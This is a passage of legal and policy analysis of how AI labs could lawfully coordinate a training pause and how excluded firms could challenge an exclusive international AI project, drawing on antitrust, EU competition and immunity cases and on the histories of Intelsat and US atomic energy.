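Labs may need an antitrust exemption even for a temporary pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four ways of pausing after a model fails a safety test. A lab that stops on its own runs little antitrust risk. If several labs sign a contract to stop together, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal *per se*, meaning the court won't consider the reasons for it. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are somewhat easier to defend. Labs don't violate antitrust law by obeying a law that requires the pause, so those that complied with a statutory training ban would be safe from antitrust suits.

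Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that would make a private pause work would also help prove in an antitrust case that competitors made an agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

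Joining another developer's project could also create a competition-law problem. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But assisting the project would probably require the other developer's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

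AI firms already cooperate in some ways without a new exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

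In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has since called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

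Congress has considered a narrower exemption. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured one in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. None appears to have become law by early December. A separate Senate bill, Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit training. They would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying or limiting training, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

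The bill doesn't specify whose training the companies may limit. Its ban on boycotts applies to sharing information but not to agreements on delay, so a consortium might claim that the bill allowed its members to cut off an outsider's access to chips. The consortium would find it very hard to prove that profit played almost no part in that decision.

### Exclusive rights in EU law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Article 106 stops governments from using exclusive rights to get around these rules, and Article 107 restricts subsidies and other state aid.

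Germany once gave its federal employment office the exclusive right to match workers with employers. The recruiters Höfner and Elser found a sales director for the company Macrotron, which refused to pay them because German law made their contract void. In *Höfner* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government breaches the EEC Treaty if it grants an exclusive right that makes abuse of a dominant position unavoidable. That happens, for example, when the holder plainly can't meet demand and the law stops anyone else from doing so.

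In *Corbeau* (1993), prosecutors had charged a Belgian businessman with breaking the postal monopoly by collecting letters from customers' homes in Liège and delivering them by noon the next day. The Court accepted that the post office might need a monopoly on profitable routes to pay for unprofitable ones, but held that the monopoly couldn't extend to separate, specialized services that posed no threat to the post office's finances. An excluded lab could argue by analogy that a project doesn't need a monopoly on large weather models. The project would answer that its monopoly exists to protect safety rather than to fund a public service, and that the Court didn't consider a safety justification in *Corbeau*.

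EU competition rules apply only to economic activity. Eurocontrol, an international organization that coordinates air traffic, has twice defeated challenges on that ground. A German airline, SAT, refused to pay its charges and accused it of abusing a dominant position. In 1994 the Court of Justice ruled that controlling airspace is a typical task of a public authority, and that collecting the charges is part of that task. SELEX, an Italian equipment maker, later complained that Eurocontrol's standards and prototype purchases favored certain suppliers. A lower court held that Eurocontrol's technical advice to governments was an economic activity, but in 2009 the Court of Justice disagreed because the advice was closely tied to air safety.

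### Three versions of a project

An AI project could resemble Eurocontrol or the German employment office, depending on its design. The table gives the likely results for three versions.

| | Who could sue | What they would want | Likely US result | Likely EU result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created by treaty and statute, sells nothing | Excluded labs | An end to the ban | They lose | They probably lose |
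| Consortium of labs with government approval | Excluded labs, customers, competition authorities | Damages or fines, and admission to the consortium | Good chance, unless a formal exemption applies | Good chance, even if Washington has approved it |
| Created by treaty and statute, sells model access | Excluded labs, start-ups refused access, competing cloud companies | An end to the ban, access to models, repayment of subsidies | The ban survives, but contractors could be liable for abuses in other markets | Best chance of narrowing the ban |

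If the project sold nothing, a European lab such as France's Mistral could still ask a national court to set aside the ban. It would argue that training models, unlike controlling airspace, is an economic activity because companies already do it for profit. The project's lawyers would reply that research for governments isn't one if nobody sells the results. They would probably win, in which case the state aid rules wouldn't apply to the project's funding either.

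The consortium would be much more exposed. If four American labs pooled their chips with a cabinet secretary's approval and persuaded chipmakers to sell only to them, a fifth lab could sue them for an illegal boycott. It could ask for admission as well as damages, citing *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). In that case, a group of railroads had bought the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court made them admit other railroads on reasonable terms. Belfield's proposed partnership could face similar suits if it gained exclusive chip sales without a statute or formal exemption.

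An American exemption wouldn't bind European authorities, which can act against foreign agreements that have substantial effects in the EU. Approval by a European government might not help either. In a 2003 case about an Italian consortium of match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must disregard a national law that requires or encourages companies to break Article 101. Companies can escape penalties for past conduct that the law required, but not for conduct it merely encouraged. Article 101 allows some useful cooperation, but not if it eliminates competition in a substantial part of the market.

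Selling model access would expose a treaty project to the *Höfner* rule. If the project held back new models for safety reasons while customers were asking for them, an excluded lab could argue that the project plainly wasn't meeting demand. Governments would defend the delay as necessary for public security, and a court might accept that defense only for the most dangerous models.

Letting the project approve outside training, as Forethought's draft treaty does, would add a conflict of interest. Greek law once let a motoring club that organized motorcycle races decide whether anyone else could hold one. In *MOTOE* (2008), the European Court of Justice found that the law broke the EC Treaty even without proof that the club had misused its power. The project's founders could avoid this conflict by giving the decision to an independent regulator.

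American law would protect the project's training monopoly but perhaps not attempts to extend it. In the satellite company PanAmSat's suit against Comsat, the American participant in Intelsat, courts distinguished Comsat's official role from its ordinary business. A lab that worked for the AI project could face a similar suit if it used early access to new models to take over the market for coding tools. A start-up that the project simply refused to serve would have a weak American case, because *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) rejected any general duty to help competitors. It would have a better case in Europe, where the Court of Justice held in 2025 that Google might be abusing its position by keeping an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, a platform it had built for outside apps.

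Competitors could also object if European governments paid for the commercial service. The European Commission must approve state aid before a government pays it, and a national court can order repayment if the government doesn't wait. Challenging aid that the Commission has approved takes longer. Austria contested the Commission's 2014 approval of British support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and lost its final appeal in 2020, when construction was well under way.

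### Access, licensing and open procurement

Excluded firms can use arguments about competition without winning an antitrust case. Legislators who would keep a monopoly for safety reasons might still agree that it should treat customers and suppliers fairly.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 offers a model for keeping early contractors from shutting out newcomers. Brownell explained that the government's wartime and postwar contractors had gained technical knowledge that could have kept other firms out. The act required the Atomic Energy Commission to license every commercial applicant who met its conditions. For five years, the commission could also require owners of important patents to license them to others. By the end of 1956, it had given more than 1,000 people and firms permits to see restricted technical information.

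Excluded AI firms could ask for access to the project's models on equal terms, licenses to its inventions, and open bidding for its contracts. Bidding would matter most under Forethought's design, in which the project hires existing AI companies. A losing bidder for an American federal contract can file a protest that usually suspends work for up to 100 days. After NASA chose only SpaceX to build a lunar lander in 2021, Blue Origin filed a protest and then a lawsuit, and lost both. It also lobbied Congress for a second lander, and in 2023 NASA awarded it a $3.4 billion contract. An international project might not have to follow such bidding rules unless its members adopted them.

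A project could offer equal access to its models and hold open bidding for data centers without giving up its monopoly on training. Sharing its training methods would weaken that monopoly.

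## Suing an international organization that has immunity

If the project were an international organization, it would probably have immunity, which prevents courts from hearing suits against it. An excluded lab with a good property or competition claim would then have to find an exception or sue someone else.

### Where immunity comes from

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gets its immunity from several sources. Its founding treaty of 1953 provided for the immunities it needed for its work. Switzerland defined them in a headquarters agreement in 1955, and France signed a similar agreement in 1965, when the site expanded across the border. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) gave it similar protection in the other member states that ratified it. Some countries also pass a statute so that their courts will apply such a treaty, as Cyprus did for the protocol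 in 2026.

Under the protocol, national courts can't hear suits over CERN's official activities, with four exceptions. CERN's governing council can waive immunity in a particular case, people can sue over accidents involving CERN's vehicles, courts can enforce certain arbitration awards against it, and anyone CERN sues can bring a related counterclaim. Police need the director-general's consent to enter CERN's buildings, except in an emergency such as a fire. CERN also can't be forced to hand over its documents. An AI project with the same protection could withhold its internal emails, so a lab would struggle to prove that the project had excluded it for political reasons.

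CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained in CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* (2007) that without immunity, one member state could refuse work permits to CERN's staff or tax the money that other members had contributed. An essay from the think tank Chatham House on a possible "CERN for AI" also counts immunity as an advantage, because it insulates the organization from political pressure.

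Immunity would be even more useful to an exclusive AI project than to CERN, since a judge in one country could otherwise interrupt work that twenty governments were paying for. It would also be harder to justify, because the project would shut companies out of frontier development and give them more reason to sue. Few companies have had reason to sue CERN, which has never stopped anyone else from building a particle accelerator.

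### The American statute

In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organizations that the President designates the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. The President can limit or withdraw an organization's immunity in light of its functions, and presidents have withheld some privileges from Interpol and Intelsat.

Excluded firms could also lobby the president. If the project's immunity came only from the International Organizations Immunities Act, a sympathetic president could remove it by executive order. Immunity in a ratified treaty would be safer, though presidents have sometimes withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

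In 1945, American courts almost never heard suits against foreign governments. The State Department adopted a narrower view of immunity in 1952, and Congress wrote that view into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. Foreign governments are immune from suits over governmental acts, but people can sue them over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. For decades it was unclear whether international organizations had kept the broader immunity of 1945.

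The US Supreme Court's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) settled the question. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that finances private companies, lent $450 million in 2008 for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the plant's owner to protect the surrounding area, and the IFC could withdraw its support if the owner didn't. An internal audit later found that the owner had broken these terms and that the IFC had supervised the project poorly. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington in 2015, claiming that coal dust, ash and water from the plant's cooling system had damaged their air, land and water.

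The Court ruled for them, 7 to 1. It held that the words "same immunity" give international organizations whatever immunity foreign governments have at the time of the suit, so the IFC was no longer absolutely immune. The IFC had warned that this reading would let one member's courts second-guess the members' collective decisions. The Court answered that the act sets only a default, and that founders can write broader immunity into an organization's treaty.

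The claimants still lost. The commercial-activity exception applies only if the suit is "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon certain acts connected with commercial activity abroad. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found that the core of the complaint was in India, where the plant operated and the harm occurred. The IFC had approved the loan in Washington, but the loan would not have been wrongful without the pollution. In April 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After seven years, no court had considered whether the IFC was responsible for the damage.

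An American lab would have less trouble with location, because its losses would occur in the United States. But the D.C. Circuit also refused to ignore the power company's part in the harm, and a similar argument would help an AI project. The project might have voted for the ban, but a US agency would be enforcing it, so a judge could easily conclude that the lab's real complaint was about government regulation.

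### Contracts with an organization

Suppliers have a much better chance, as the Third Circuit's *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010) shows. OSS Nokalva, a New Jersey company, had licensed software tools to the European Space Agency (ESA) under agreements signed between 1996 and 2004, and it accused ESA of passing the software to others and failing to pay. Most of the agreements accepted the authority of New Jersey's courts, although ESA said it had left that clause in by mistake.

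Nine years before *Jam*, the judges held that ESA had only the immunity of a foreign government. They saw no good reason to give a group of states more protection than each would have alone, and worried that governments might otherwise use organizations to escape their legal obligations. Because ESA conceded that a government could be sued over such a contract, the judges didn't need to decide whether the clause was a mistake.

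The table below applies these rulings to an AI project that relied only on the 1945 act. An activity is commercial if private companies engage in that type of activity, even if the project does it for a public purpose.

| What the project did | Would it probably be immune in the United States? |
| --- | --- |
| Voted to lower the compute threshold | Yes, because limiting what other companies may do is an act of government |
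| Refused to let a lab train above the threshold | Yes, for the same reason |
| Failed to pay an American chipmaker | No |
| Copied software it had licensed from an American lab | No, if the suit concerned the license |
| Refused to sell model access to an American start-up | Probably not, but the start-up would still need a valid claim |

The main complaint of most excluded firms would therefore be the one that American courts were least likely to hear.

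### Treaties that give fuller immunity

The founders could also block the commercial claims. The treaties behind the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund protect both organizations from every form of legal process unless they waive immunity. The US Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that the United States gave the Organization of American States similar protection in return for a promise to provide other ways of settling disputes.

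A promise like that may be hard to enforce. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's immunity treaty requires it to provide a way to settle private claims, but the UN refused to consider the victims' demands for compensation. The victims sued in New York, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the UN was immune even if it had broken that duty.

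Broad immunity in a treaty doesn't necessarily protect an organization in countries that haven't joined. The European Space Agency (ESA) is immune under its convention unless its council waives immunity, but the United States isn't a member, and the convention didn't block OSS Nokalva's suit there. ESA avoided a trial in Germany, which is a member.

### Europe's test of a reasonable alternative

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked at ESA's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany, from 1977. Other companies employed them and supplied their services to ESA. When the arrangement ended in 1990, they argued that a German law on temporary workers had made them ESA employees. German courts at every level accepted ESA's immunity, so the two men complained that Germany had denied them their right of access to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights.

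In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that immunity serves a legitimate purpose by protecting organizations from interference by individual governments. But it said that states can't escape their human rights duties by handing a task to an organization. An important consideration was whether the claimants had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. Waite and Kennedy could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board, or sued the companies that had hired them out.

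A European lab such as Mistral could use this test against an AI project that offered no remedy. The government's best answer would be that Mistral could challenge the national law that imposed the ban. That remedy would probably be adequate for a claim against the ban, but not for a claim that the project had stolen Mistral's training methods.

An organization can keep its immunity even when claimants have no alternative to suing it. In 2013 the same court let the Netherlands recognize the UN's immunity from a suit by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995, although they had no other way to bring a claim against the UN. The court gave great weight to the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. Governments would surely describe an AI project as a security measure too, but that argument would be weaker if the Security Council hadn't created the project.

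### Suing the national agency, the host state or a contractor

A lab's most promising alternative to suing the project is to sue the agency that enforces the ban. The project's immunity doesn't cover a US or French regulator, and if a court strikes down the regulator's rule, the lab can train in that country, even though the court can't change the project's vote. The EU's Court of Justice did something similar in *Kadi* (2008). The Security Council had ordered governments to freeze the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, and the EU had passed a regulation to do so. The court couldn't review the Security Council's order, but it annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him.

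Suing the host state would achieve less. As in *Waite and Kennedy*, the case would be about whether the state was right to grant immunity, and a lab that won might get only modest damages. Asking governments to intervene may not work either. Waite and Kennedy asked Germany and Britain to press ESA's council for a waiver. Germany referred them to the appeals board, Britain didn't reply, and the council refused. ESA's rules also let a member state take the agency to arbitration over damage the agency has caused. If the AI project had such a rule, Mistral could ask France to bring its case, but France would have to be willing to confront a project it helped create.

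Contractors would be easier to sue, especially under Forethought's design, in which existing AI companies do the project's work. An excluded lab could accuse a contractor of poaching its trade secrets, for example. The contractor might claim a share of the project's immunity. Law360's *Derivative Sovereign Immunity Protects Navy Asbestos Contractor, 3rd Circuit Says* (2024) reports that a company running a government-owned nuclear test laboratory escaped an asbestos suit because it had followed its contract with the Navy. But American courts have been less generous to companies working for foreign governments. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli company that WhatsApp had sued over spyware NSO sold to governments. (Comsat had immunity only for its official role in Intelsat.)

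None of these contractor claims would lift the ban, because the contractor didn't impose it.

### Why member states may not answer for the project

A creditor who can't collect from an international organization will naturally try to sue its members, which usually have plenty of money. The collapse of the International Tin Council shows why this may fail. The council, whose members were 23 states and the European Economic Community, bought and sold tin to keep the price stable. It ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal brokers about £900 million, according to Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming*.

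Britain offered to pay its share of the losses and urged the other members to do the same, but negotiations broke down in March 1986, a minister told Parliament (Hansard 1986). The creditors sued the member states. They argued that the council was only a name its members traded under, that the members had in effect guaranteed its debts, that they were liable under international law, and that the council had acted as their agent.

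In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected all four arguments. British law had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so it was a separate legal person and the only party that owed the creditors money. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of a rule of international law making members liable, and added that British courts couldn't have enforced one without a statute. He also pointed out that if members were liable, every creditor would have collected the full amount from Britain, which would then have had to recover their shares from 22 other governments.

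The member states won because they weren't liable, not because they were immune. The Court of Appeal had said in *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) that the tin contracts were commercial, so the states wouldn't have been immune if they had been liable. The international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins warned in a report on the liability of member states that immunity could be a second obstacle in other cases.

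The creditors eventually got some of their money through a settlement. The members agreed to pay £182.5 million in March 1990, with Britain contributing up to £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990). The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance* put the settlement at slightly more than a third of what the 36 creditors had originally demanded.

Banks and chipmakers that remember this case would want written guarantees from governments before lending or selling to an AI project on credit. Excluded firms should want them too if the project promises compensation. A guarantee in the founding treaty alone might be useless in a British court, so firms would need it in a contract or statute as well. (Foreign investors may also have treaty claims against a member, but only for that member's own conduct.)

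### Giving excluded firms a claims tribunal

The founders could avoid many of these disputes by setting up an independent tribunal to hear claims against the project. CERN has similar obligations under its protocol. It must include arbitration clauses in its written contracts with suppliers, send most staff disputes to an international tribunal, and provide a fair and binding way to settle claims for damage it causes.

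A credible tribunal would help the project keep its immunity in Europe, where courts consider whether claimants have another way to seek a remedy. In 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld a decision to let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defense organization that had an appeals board. The lower court had found the board insufficiently independent, partly because the organization's council appointed the board's members for short terms. An AI project's immunity would be more secure if an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, chose the tribunal's judges.

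In the United States, the case for a tribunal is more political than legal, since the Haiti ruling suggests that the project could keep treaty immunity without one. But a tribunal could make it easier for Congress to grant that immunity and for courts to accept the loss of existing claims. In their 1981 agreement over the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran moved American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts and into a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran's frozen assets funded a $1 billion account to pay awards. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), partly because the companies could take their claims to the tribunal. The tribunal has since awarded Americans more than $2 billion.

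The founders would also have to decide what the tribunal could order. They would probably let it award money and review refusals to allow outside training, but not suspend the ban. Excluded firms would press for the tribunal to be able to order interim payments, because the Iranian claims took many years to resolve and a lab without a new model might not survive that long.

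## How private satellite companies ended Intelsat's monopoly

Private companies have helped end an international technology monopoly before, although they lost in court. From the mid-1960s, Intelsat, an organization of member states, carried nearly all international satellite traffic outside the Soviet bloc. Two small American companies, Orion and PanAmSat, set out to compete with it in the early 1980s. By 2001, Intelsat was a private company and PanAmSat was one of its main competitors.

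### Who owned Intelsat

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite system. Officials expected AT&T to serve mainly the busy routes between rich countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They wanted a system that also reached developing countries, as part of the Cold War contest for influence.

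In 1962, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite system with other countries. Comsat sold half its founding shares to telephone carriers and half to the public, raising $200 million. Each group had six seats on the board, and the U.S. president appointed three more directors. AT&T became the largest shareholder, which gave it a stake in the project that replaced its own satellite project.

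The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement in 1964. Comsat managed the system, and the United States had 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions also needed some allied support. The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in 1973 and gave every member government one vote in an Assembly of Parties. Each government also named a "signatory", usually the state telephone monopoly, to invest in the satellites in proportion to its use of them. Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system, also depended on use, but nobody could cast more than 40%.

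Comsat, the American signatory, was the only company that could sell access to Intelsat in the United States, so even AT&T had to buy from it.

### How the treaty discouraged rivals

The 1971 treaty aimed at a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system" but didn't forbid other systems. Under Article XIV(d), a member had to consult Intelsat's Assembly before the member or one of its companies set up a separate international system for public use. The Assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's or cause it "significant economic harm". It had six months to respond and could only make recommendations.

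Other controls were harder to get around. A 1965 presidential directive barred launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, and Western Europe had no suitable rocket of its own until 1979. A rival also needed permission to deliver its signal ("landing rights") in every country it served. It usually had to get this permission from, or with the help of, the state telephone company, which was usually a part owner of Intelsat.

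In their 1990 article *Lost in Space*, the economists Hahn and Kroszner argued that Intelsat applied the economic-harm test unfairly. Intelsat assumed that every circuit on a private satellite would replace one of its own, even if it didn't offer the new service. But it readily approved regional systems owned by its members' telephone companies, such as Europe's Eutelsat.

### Orion and PanAmSat

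Several companies asked the FCC in 1983 for permission to compete with Intelsat. The FCC held the applications at the Reagan administration's request while officials argued over policy, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*. Intelsat's other members strongly opposed competition, fearing it would destroy the network and hurt less developed regions most. In April 1984 the signatories unanimously resolved not to support separate systems. Comsat voted for the resolution but then, on State Department instructions, presented a statement in favor of separate systems.

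On November 28, 1984, Reagan (1984) determined that satellite systems separate from Intelsat's were "required in the national interest". But his administration attached conditions that protected Intelsat's main source of revenue, telephone calls. Competitors could sell or lease capacity only for communications that didn't connect to the public telephone network. Hahn and Kroszner pointed out that this ruled out even a company's internal phone system if employees could also use it to call other businesses. Each competitor also needed permission from at least one foreign country, and the United States had to consult Intelsat. Congress wrote these conditions into law in 1985.

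PanAmSat's founder, Rene Anselmo, ran a Spanish-language television network and was angry about Intelsat's prices and service. He mortgaged his house to help pay for a satellite, which he launched in June 1988 without insurance or commercial customers, according to Next TV's *The Little Satellite Company That Could*. The satellite was cleared to serve only the United States and Peru, and sat almost unused for a year.

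Anselmo campaigned with insults, sending sarcastic open letters to FCC commissioners and heads of government and publishing cartoons about satellite policy that starred Spot, a dog who always left a puddle. To win CNN as his first major customer in 1989, he offered it a free year of transmission and a $1 million satellite dish. When PanAmSat negotiated in Latin America, Intelsat responded by offering new services at much lower prices.

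Orion, which wanted to serve the busier Atlantic route, had a harder time. In July 1989 Intelsat found that Orion would cause it significant economic harm, its first such finding. It let the company proceed only after the United States and Britain promised to limit Orion's services. Orion didn't launch a satellite until 1994, eleven years after it applied.

The remaining barriers came down at different times.

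| Barrier | Who controlled it | How it eased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American license | FCC | PanAmSat got preliminary approval in 1985 and final approval in 1987 |
| Landing rights | Each country | Many countries, including France, began to grant them in 1990 |
| Ban on public telephone traffic | US government | Officials relaxed it from 1991 and had lifted it by 1997 |
| Consultation over economic harm | Intelsat's members | It ended with privatization in 2001 |

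### Alpha Lyracom v. Comsat

PanAmSat also sued Comsat under the antitrust laws in July 1989, under the name Alpha Lyracom. It alleged that Comsat had joined the other signatories in a boycott, delayed Intelsat's consultations and set prices without regard to cost. It also accused Comsat of refusing to do business with it and telling potential customers that PanAmSat wouldn't get the approvals it needed.

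John Keenan, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the suit in 1990, ruling that Comsat shared the immunity provided by Intelsat's headquarters agreement. On appeal, Newman (1991), in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation*, agreed that Comsat was immune when it acted as the American signatory. Congress had created Comsat to help decide how much competition to allow, he reasoned, so it couldn't have meant to punish Comsat for those decisions. But Comsat was not immune for its ordinary business of selling satellite access to American carriers, so the appeals court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint to cover only that business.

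The distinction left PanAmSat without its best evidence. In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (1996), Judge Keenan ruled that PanAmSat could not use the 1984 resolution to prove a conspiracy or demand information about how the signatories had carried it out. He had earlier refused to let the company add 17 foreign telephone companies and their parents as defendants. The two sides had exchanged more than 330,000 pages of documents, but Keenan found too little evidence of a conspiracy and ruled for Comsat without a trial. PanAmSat appealed only his decisions about the resolution, and the Second Circuit ruled against it in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997).

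The case had lasted almost eight years. Anselmo had died in 1995, a few weeks after launching the satellite that completed PanAmSat's global coverage. An AI lab that sued a company representing the United States in an exclusive project could face the same problem.

### The ORBIT Act and privatization

In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a new competitor, New Skies, and in 1999 its members agreed in principle to privatize the rest. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which gave Intelsat until April 2001 to privatize, with a possible extension. If Intelsat missed the deadline or privatized in a way that harmed competition, the FCC was to restrict its access to the American market.

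Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, with its former signatories as shareholders. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to make sure the company kept serving all regions. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes how the organization still protects members' rights to certain orbital frequencies, for example if the company goes bankrupt. Intelsat bought PanAmSat in 2006, after the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006) approved the transfer of PanAmSat's licenses.

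### Why the monopoly ended

Anselmo's campaign can't have caused the most important decision, Reagan's 1984 determination. PanAmSat had three people in an office near Anselmo's home that year, and most of its publicity seems to have come after the determination. The early applicants mattered because without them the government would have had no reason to decide the question in 1984.

The change in American policy was probably essential, because an American company couldn't have launched without an FCC license and the FCC was waiting for the White House. Officials also had evidence that competition worked. The FCC had allowed it in domestic satellite service since the early 1970s, and by 1990 a private business line from New York to Los Angeles could cost less than a third as much as one from New York to London. The breakup of AT&T in January 1984 had also made telephone monopolies look less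 inevitable.

American policy let competitors in, but fiber-optic cables better explain why more than 100 other governments gave up Intelsat. The first fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988, and during the 1990s cables took over most of the ordinary calls that the American conditions had been protecting for Intelsat. State telephone companies owned at least part of nearly all of these cables, so they could move their traffic without losing their customers, and they had less and less reason to defend Intelsat.

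Deregulation abroad removed another obstacle, since an American license was of little use in a country that refused landing rights. PanAmSat got many of its landing rights after 1989, when broadcasters wanted live pictures from Eastern Europe. During the 1990s, many governments privatized their telephone companies and opened their markets, so Intelsat's owners increasingly had competitors at home as well.

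Competition had not clearly ended Intelsat's dominance before Congress passed the ORBIT Act. A 1998 study publicized by PanAmSat found that Intelsat's profit margins had not changed as rivals entered the market, according to SpaceDaily. PanAmSat had an interest in that conclusion, but if it was correct, the ORBIT Act did more than confirm a change that competition had already brought about. The American government seems to have started opening the market, cables and foreign deregulation made the change hard to reverse, and private lobbying helped speed it up.

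### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

Forethought treats early Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. Countries reached an international agreement only two years after the law that founded Comsat, and the system achieved global coverage five years later. Forethought credits the speed to the small number of negotiating countries and the decision to sign an interim agreement first. The United States could have built a system alone, but it gained legitimacy by sharing one, while its allies gained access to the technology and some influence over it.

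Forethought's draft AI treaty uses weighted voting modeled on Intelsat's. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need two-thirds. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

The 2025 paper focuses on Intelsat's early years and says little about how private companies broke into the market. It acknowledges that AI has more important military uses than communications satellites, and that private companies already own most AI technology. Both differences matter to excluded firms, but two others probably matter more.

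Nobody thought a rival satellite could cause a catastrophe. At worst, Intelsat's members predicted that their network would collapse and poor countries would get worse service, and even that was doubtful. Hahn and Kroszner noted that several studies, including one Intelsat commissioned, found no subsidy from busy routes to poor countries. The United States could therefore let in one competitor with limited services and see what happened. Supporters of an exclusive AI project would say that trying this with AI was too dangerous, so cheaper or better service wouldn't be a sufficient argument for ending the monopoly. Excluded firms would have to persuade governments that the danger was smaller than they thought, or that private labs could manage it.

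Governments could change their minds about that. Forethought's draft says ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what its developers intend.

The other difference is that the United States, Intelsat's leading member, wanted competition. Intelsat allocated votes by use, and other countries' use had grown faster, so the American share of votes had fallen to about a quarter by 1990. American companies stood to gain from entering the market, and the United States had less to lose by letting them. Forethought's draft ties votes and profits to ownership rather than use, so the United States would keep 52% of both. An American president would therefore give up much more by allowing competitors to an AI project than Reagan did by allowing competitors to Intelsat.

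AI labs would also face a higher legal barrier than the satellite companies did. Reagan could approve separate satellite systems without changing the Intelsat treaty, because Intelsat could only make recommendations. Under Forethought's draft, a lab could train above the limit only if the project approved it or the members amended the treaty.

Excluded AI firms, however, would have far more money than PanAmSat and would be defending an existing business. No company was selling international satellite service when governments founded Intelsat, and its first serious private challengers appeared almost twenty years later, whereas an AI project would face challengers from the first day.

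## How the 1946 US monopoly on atomic energy was opened to industry

Governments took control of atomic power before it was a business, as they did with satellite communication in the early 1960s. In 1946 the US Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on atomic energy, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to build and own reactors. Companies had asked for this for years, but fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union probably mattered more. Most electric utilities held back even after the law allowed them to take part.

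### What the government reserved for itself

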